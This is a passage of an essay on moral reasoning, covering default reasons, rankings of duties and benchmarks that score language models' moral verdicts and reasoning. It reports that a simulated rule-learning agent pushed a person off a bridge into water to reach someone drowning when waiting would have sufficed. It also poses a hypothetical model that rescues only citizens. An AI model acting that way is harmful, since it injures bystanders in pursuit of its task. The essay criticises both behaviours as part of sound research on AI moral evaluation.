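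Väyrynen compares "promises give reasons to keep them" with "turtles live to a grand old age". The second statement is true even though most turtles die in infancy. In the same way, promises can give reasons even if most promises don't.

The promise rule therefore combines a moral claim, that a promise is a reason unless something undermines it, with a presumption that nothing has undermined it here. Two people can agree on the moral claim and reasonably differ on the presumption. If a description said that most books lent in Sam's town were stolen, a model that asked where Sam got his book would not be giving promises any less weight.

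Väyrynen also argues that default reasons give no special support to particularism. Holism concerns possible cases, so it allows that some reasons happen to count the same way in every actual case. Similarly, someone may believe that every actual war is wrong without believing that every possible war would be. Holism could therefore be true even if a rule has no exceptions in a thousand cases, and finding many exceptions doesn't show that there are no principles.

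McKeever and Ridge consider two other ways to defend default reasons. Little and Mark Lance suggest that we can understand exceptional cases only through the normal one. For example, we understand why lying is acceptable in the board game Diplomacy only because we know it is normally wrong. McKeever and Ridge reply that this is true of any reason that sometimes fails to count, so it doesn't set pain apart from shoelace colour. They think a pragmatic version of the distinction between default and other reasons is defensible, but it might show only that pain matters more in circumstances like ours.

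### Where the ranking comes from

In the dispute over the ship, the ranking came from the legal system, in which federal law prevails over state law. No similar authority ranks saving a child above returning a book. If we give the rescue priority because it would plainly be wrong to let the child drown, we assume the verdict in case (a), which we wanted the ranking to explain. If we adjust the ranking until every verdict matches our intuitions, the theory describes those verdicts but does not justify them.

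A ranking is more useful if we choose it using some cases and it then settles others. For example, if we rank the hospital visit above returning the book, and returning the book above waiting with the locked-out neighbour, then the hospital visit must outrank waiting with the neighbour. If that also seems right, the ranking gains some support. If it seems wrong, we have to give up one of the three judgements, possibly one we were sure of at first. The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. The adjustment can correct some of our intuitions, but people who start from different intuitions may still end up with different rankings.

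A deeper moral theory could supply the ranking instead. On Moore's view, the rescue has priority because it does more good. But then the amount of good decides each case, and a fixed ranking of duties is only a rough guide. The ranking would be wrong whenever fulfilling a normally weaker duty did more good.

### Agents that learn from a judge

An agent can also learn its ranking from a judge's corrections, as in the design by Baum and colleagues. Their agent starts with no moral rules. After each correction, it adds the judge's rule, if it is new, and ranks it above every rule it was acting on. Suppose the agent waits for someone to cross a bridge while another person drowns. The judge says it should have rescued the drowning person, and from then on the rescue rule outranks the waiting rule.

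*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a first working version that uses a program as the judge. In the simulations, the agent learned the judge's rules and their ranking and acted on them consistently.

Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but their update rule can fail even when the judge is consistent. Suppose the judge ranks three duties, from highest to lowest, as staying reachable by phone for your child's school, visiting a friend in hospital, and returning a book. An agent has learned the duties but not their order. It has time for only one errand and returns the book, keeping its phone on. The judge tells it that it should have gone to the hospital. The agent now correctly ranks the visit above returning the book, but it also wrongly ranks the visit above staying reachable, which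 had nothing to do with the mistake.

Later, the friend is in a ward with no phone signal. The agent visits anyway, and the judge says it should have stayed reachable. The agent now ranks each of the two duties above the other. By Horty's definitions, each rule defeats the other, so the agent recognises neither duty when they next conflict. The agent would avoid this if it ranked the new rule only above the rules it conflicts with.

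A more serious problem appeared in one of Dargasz's simulations, where a person on the bridge blocked the agent's way to a person in the water. The agent pushed the person on the bridge into the water to reach the other. Another agent, trained with numerical rewards for moral behaviour, waited for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time.

Dargasz argues that the rival had merely learned how long people take to drown in this simulation, which would be dangerous to rely on elsewhere. That is a good objection to the rival, but it doesn't make the push right if there was time to wait. Baum and colleagues define two duties as conflicting if no single next step serves both. Waiting briefly and then making the rescue would fulfil both duties, but the agent treats them as conflicting and uses its ranking to choose between them. The mistake is in the facts the agent receives about what it can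 do, so correcting its ranking wouldn't fix it.

Learning from corrections also leaves open who should be the judge. In the thesis, Dargasz doubts that just any individual or group should have this authority, and worries that relying on public opinion would make popularity the standard of right and wrong. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists, using fair voting procedures, or starting the agent with a few rules that many ethical theories support, but acknowledges that none of these fully solves the problem.

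Baum and colleagues distinguish between an act that the agent's own reasons support and one that the actual moral reasons support. An agent that follows its learned rules perfectly does what its own reasons support, but the actual moral reasons support the same act only if the judge was right.

### Coherent people who disagree

Suppose two students, Claire and Paul, face the choice Sartre described between joining the Free French and staying with their mothers. Claire ranks joining higher, while Paul ranks staying higher. Each student's sister then offers to look after their mother, so neither student needs to stay. Paul now decides he ought to join, and Claire still thinks she ought to. When the sisters fall ill, Paul goes back to thinking he ought to stay.

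Both students revised their verdicts coherently. Each changed their verdict only when a new fact affected the reason behind it, and Paul returned to his first verdict when that reason applied again. But if we graded Paul against Claire's ranking, we would mark two of his three verdicts wrong.

A coherent reasoner can also have terrible rules. Suppose a model has a rule that people must be rescued only if they are citizens of its user's country. When told that a foreign child is drowning, it answers that you should return Sam's book. When then told that the child is a citizen, it answers that you should save her. Neither the colour of the book nor the order of the facts changes its answers. This model meets all four demands on revision, but nobody should take its advice. To reject it, we have to judge the content of its rules, for example by holding that citizenship has no bearing on whether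 to save a child.

### Degrees of wrongness and uncertain facts

Yes-or-no rules have difficulty with facts that are only probable. Suppose you see splashing in the canal and think there is a one-in-twenty chance that a child is drowning. If the rescue rule applies only when drowning is more likely than not, you should walk on and return the book, which is clearly wrong. If we lower the threshold to one in twenty, the agent on the bridge should push someone into the water when there is only a one-in-twenty chance that another person is drowning, which is also wrong. The right threshold depends on what is at stake on both sides, which a ranking of duties does not include.

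Sometimes adding a rule is enough. For example, a duty to go and look when you see splashing covers the first case without any calculation, if there is time to look.

Dargasz ran simulations in which a person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, so their chance of surviving three steps was 0.7³, or about 34%. The agent failed to save the person in most runs, but still gave the rescue strict priority over the safety of anyone on the bridge. Dargasz accepts that this strictness can be called fanatical, a charge critics also make against ethical theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. An agent trained on rewards can respond to probabilities, but it might change its behaviour for no moral reason when the risk rises from 10% to 11%.

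Verdicts also come in degrees. Returning the book an hour late breaks your promise, and so does keeping it for a year, but the second is much worse. A ranking determines which duty prevails, but not by how much. We therefore cannot use it to work out how small an emergency has to be before it no longer excuses you, or when several small favours together outweigh a promise.

A tester could ask models how wrong each act is and score how the answers rank the acts. Verdict probabilities can't replace these answers, because they only measure how often a model gives a verdict. A model could answer "wrong" in 60% of runs for either a minor wrong or a serious one.

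### Scoring reasoning instead of verdicts

Because reasonable people disagree, some philosophers think tests should pay less attention to verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers evaluating the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 tested whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only 10 tested whether its verdicts fell within a reasonable range. None tested whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdict.

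Snoswell and colleagues argue that most complex moral questions have no attainable ground truth, and that combining many people's judgements can produce an inconsistent set. They would instead look for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for them, consistency across morally similar cases, and reasonable mistakes.

Their argument about ground truth does not apply to a test that supplies rules and requires the model to work out what follows from them, but it does if a tester presents one ranking's verdicts as the correct moral answers. Formal tests also suit their demand for consistency, since testers can use a theory to identify which differences between cases should matter.

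Snoswell and colleagues make another criticism that is harder to answer. They found that almost every test gives the model a short description in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. The questions about Sam's book do this too, so they can't show whether a model planning your afternoon would notice the child in the canal.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning directly, using 23,018 criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 moral dilemmas. A criterion might be that a good answer considers a certain person's interests or avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model judges whether an answer meets it.

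To check that the criteria did not favour one verdict, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score. The difference was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a gap of several hundredths. The scores also show that a high mark is hard to get, even for experts trying to reason well.

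The models, all from 2025, met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but 48% of the criteria on logical reasoning, which cover how an answer weighs competing considerations. These figures are based on the models' visible thinking or summaries of it. In several model families, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar argue that the wording of the criteria explains much of this apparent weakness. The instructions for *MoReBench* require each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this requirement and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

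More general criteria are easier to meet, so some increase was likely whether or not the old ones were unfair. Better evidence comes from 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by a human and one by a model, that made much the same point. The same answers met the human's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. Zhu and Lazar found that the human versions often included extra conditions, for example that an answer must discuss something "honestly". This supports their claim that wording matters, but the eight-point gap is much smaller than the 18 points that rewriting the criteria added to scores.

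Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the small model analyses these dilemmas almost as well as Claude, or the new criteria no longer separate good analysis from adequate analysis. Chiu and colleagues also collected deliberately weak arguments from experts, and scoring those with the same criteria would help show which explanation is right. Zhu and Lazar themselves caution that such criteria cannot establish whether a recommendation follows logically from the considerations an answer lists.

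Answer format can lower scores for reasoning, as it does for verdicts. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave models passages about ethical theories and asked them to supply the missing premises or conclusion of an argument. Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51. Many lost marks for listing extra claims or for splitting one claim into two correct halves. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. The model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader, and the study had no human baseline.

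A formal theory could replace the grader for one part of the reasoning, namely which reasons still count and what has defeated the others. In case (b), the right explanation is that the lifeguard has removed the need for a rescue, so your promise to Sam stands. An answer could satisfy a list of criteria by mentioning the promise, the child and the lifeguard, yet wrongly treat the lifeguard's arrival as a reason to keep the book. A solver can detect this mistake if the tester also asks whether each reason still counts.
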